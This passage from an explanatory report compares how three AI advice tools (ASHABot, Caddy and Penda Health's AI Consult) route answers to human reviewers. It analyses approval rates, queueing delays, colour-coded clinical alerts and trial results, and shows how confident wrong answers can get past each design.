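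The 80% figure is the supervisors' approval rate, so it doesn't measure accuracy directly. It includes any wrong drafts that the supervisors missed, and some of the other 20% may have needed only a change of wording. Suppose 10 of every 100 drafts contain an error and supervisors catch seven of them. Advisers would then receive three wrong answers with a supervisor's approval, and might trust them more than answers from an ordinary chatbot. To measure accuracy, someone would have to check a sample of approved answers against the rules without knowing what the supervisor had decided.

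Advisers' confidence is an even weaker measure of accuracy, since they can feel confident about wrong advice. "Twice as likely" is also hard to interpret without the starting figure, because it could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. The finding about resolved problems is potentially more useful, but DSIT doesn't say who decided that a problem was resolved or whether the advice was correct. The summary also omits the number of advisers and clients, so readers can't judge how precise the results are.

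Caddy's four minutes is fast enough for many client conversations, and far faster than ASHABot's 59 hours. Caddy needs only one reviewer per question, who starts from a draft, while ASHABot needed replies from at least three nurse-midwives, who had to write their own answers. But a draft makes it easier for the reviewer to accept a plausible mistake.

Checking every draft could create a bottleneck as more advisers join. Supervisors must read all 100 drafts to find the 20 that need changes. If questions arrive at random and review times vary, a standard model of queues gives the average wait before a review starts as

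$$\text{wait} = s \times \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where *s* is the average review time and *ρ* is the share of the supervisor's time spent on reviews. Suppose a review takes two minutes. If reviews take up half of the supervisor's time, the average wait is two minutes. If they take up 90%, it is 18 minutes, which is too long for a client on the telephone.

Experienced advisers could approve drafts themselves, which would remove the queue but also the check by a second person. An adviser usually asks Caddy because she is unsure of the answer, so she may be the least able to spot a mistake in the draft. Offices could limit self-approval to topics on which supervisors rarely find errors and have a supervisor check a random sample afterwards. Alternatively, supervisors could review only drafts with low confidence scores, but a wrong answer with a high score would then reach the adviser unchecked.

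### AI Consult: what the colours mean

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where most patients see a clinical officer, a non-doctor with three years of training and a year's internship. Clinical officers can often judge medical advice from their own knowledge, so results from these clinics may not apply to caseworkers or ASHAs. Still, clinical officers treat patients of all ages with all kinds of complaints, often without a specialist to ask.

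*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda Health and OpenAI, describes how AI Consult works. Each time a clinician finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, GPT-4o reads what she has written and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
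|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell that she can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical concern | A pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing |

The colour shows how concerning the model rates the clinician's decision, not how confident it is in that rating. If she prescribes an antibiotic for a cold, she may see red whether the model's confidence is low or high. Korom and colleagues say red means a high probability or a high severity of harm. A clinician might want to know the two separately, because a small chance of a fatal reaction calls for a different response from a near-certain but minor problem.

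Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming. The tick solved this, but it can also look like approval, although it means only that the model found no problems.

Penda set the boundaries between the colours by giving the model instructions and examples. Early versions showed red too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that standard. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, still trigger a red alert. The tool needs to show enough alerts to catch dangerous decisions, but not so many that clinicians learn to click past them.

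### Harmful advice in the first version

In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to press a button to ask for feedback, and the tool showed no colours. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 uses of this version from July to September 2024 and found hallucinations in 3.4% of the responses. In one, the model took "FGC" to mean female genital circumcision when the clinician meant "fair general condition".

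The doctors judged 115 responses, or 7.8%, potentially harmful. In 67 of these cases, or 58%, clinicians' final notes fully or partly reflected the advice. Clinicians acted on only about 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk in their original notes. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the tool's advice.

At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation than clinicians preferring bad advice. The researchers re-examined the most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician can "follow" such advice by changing nothing, whereas acting on helpful advice means revising her own decision. In the colour-coded version, this failure would appear as a green tick next to the clinician's wrong choice.

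### Fewer errors once clinicians responded to red

Korom and colleagues studied the colour-coded version in 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda randomly assigned about half the clinicians at each clinic to have access. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits and included 57 clinicians with AI Consult and 49 without it. For those without it, the model still assessed each record, but they didn't see the results.

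A panel of 108 doctors rated notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The table shows results from March onwards, after an introductory month. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
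| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

All four reductions were statistically significant, though the one for tests was only narrowly so. The exact error rates are less certain, because doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis.

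The warnings achieved little at first. About 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red rating, whether or not the clinician saw the alerts. In the introductory month, the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4%, which was not statistically significant. Some alerts were slow or not reliably visible. Penda fixed these faults, appointed colleagues at each clinic to coach clinicians, and told each clinician how often they left problems in red compared with their peers. By the end, the share of visits left in red had fallen to 20% for clinicians with AI Consult but was still 40% for the others.

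The share of visits with a red rating on the model's first check also fell from 45% to 35% in the group with AI Consult, but stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Clinicians with AI Consult may have learned to provide better care, but they could also have learned to write notes that avoided red ratings, and their notes did become longer. The doctors' ratings don't fully settle which explanation is right because they were also based on the notes.

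This extra care lengthened the median visit from 13.0 minutes without AI Consult to 16.4 with it, and the difference was greatest when the model had made many checks. After eight days, 3.8% of patients seen with the tool and 4.3% of those seen without it said they were not feeling better, which was not a significant difference.

### Errors behind a green tick

Korom and colleagues also compared the final colour for each part of a visit with the doctors' ratings.

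| Type of error | Error rate when left in red | When left in yellow | When left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours ranked visits in the right order except on the choice of tests, where they gave the clinician almost no information. But one in five diagnoses left in green still contained an error, as did one in three treatment plans.

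The width of the published confidence intervals indicates roughly how many visits received each colour, which gives an estimated AUROC of about 0.6 for both diagnosis and treatment. More than a quarter of the diagnostic errors had a green tick, and about half were yellow, which clinicians could ignore. These figures cover only errors that remained at the end of the visit, after clinicians had resolved some problems. The disagreement among the doctors would also make any warning system look less accurate than it was.

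In *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a report by the American public broadcaster NPR, a clinical officer described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow message from the tool suggested checking his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She said she would otherwise have missed it. She finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and thinks the rest are seldom wrong.

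### A randomised trial with patients' outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. From April to July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care and serious errors such as a missed diagnosis.

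Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%. The 95% interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial did not show a benefit. NPR reported the estimate as a 23% decrease in failures and noted that it was not significant, but the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

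The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a modest improvement. One of the researchers told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. The trial found better clinical notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, but notes are an indirect measure of patients' health.

Doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of cases, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The doctors considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases. Clinicians had to acknowledge the pop-up alerts, but Agweyu and colleagues had added no incentives to follow them.

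Like the Los Angeles caseworkers, these clinicians left a lot of good advice unused. But the review of red alerts included no green ratings, so it can't show how often the model gave a green tick to a dangerous decision.

### How a confident wrong answer gets through each system

| | ASHABot | Caddy | AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers human review | The bot finds no answer | Every draft | The model finds a problem with a decision |
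| Who reviews | Several nurse-midwives | A supervisor | The clinician who made the decision |
| Typical wait | 59 hours, if an answer comes at all | 4 minutes | About 3 seconds |
| What it misses | Wrong answers the bot gives without doubt | Wrong drafts that convince the supervisor | Mistakes that the model marks green |

In the earlier example of the 58-year-old SNAP client, a tool like ASHABot might retrieve an old manual with the outdated rule that the work limit ends at 54, and tell the caseworker that the client was exempt. Because the tool would have an answer, it wouldn't pass the question to anyone else.

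With a tool like Caddy, a supervisor would see the draft. She would correct it if she knew that the upper age was now 64, but she might approve it if she relied on the same outdated manual. Of the three designs, only reviewing every draft gives a person the chance to catch any error. How many she catches depends on what she knows and how carefully she reads after dozens of correct drafts.

With a tool like AI Consult, the caseworker would record her own decision first. If she wrote "exempt", a model that had learned the old rule would show green. If she correctly wrote that the limit applied, it might show red, which could lead her to change a right answer to a wrong one. Severity colours are most useful when the model is right about something the worker has overlooked, and most harmful when the model is wrong and the worker gives in.

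A benefits office could combine these systems by referring unanswered questions to a specialist, having supervisors review every answer that could stop a client's payments, and using colours to point out missing information in the caseworker's notes. It would still need to check some of the unflagged answers against the current rules rather than the documents the tool had searched. If a supervisor checked 100 unflagged answers at random and found no errors, she could be 95% confident that their true error rate was below about 3%. In a study the size of ASHABot's, that would have meant checking about one answer a day.
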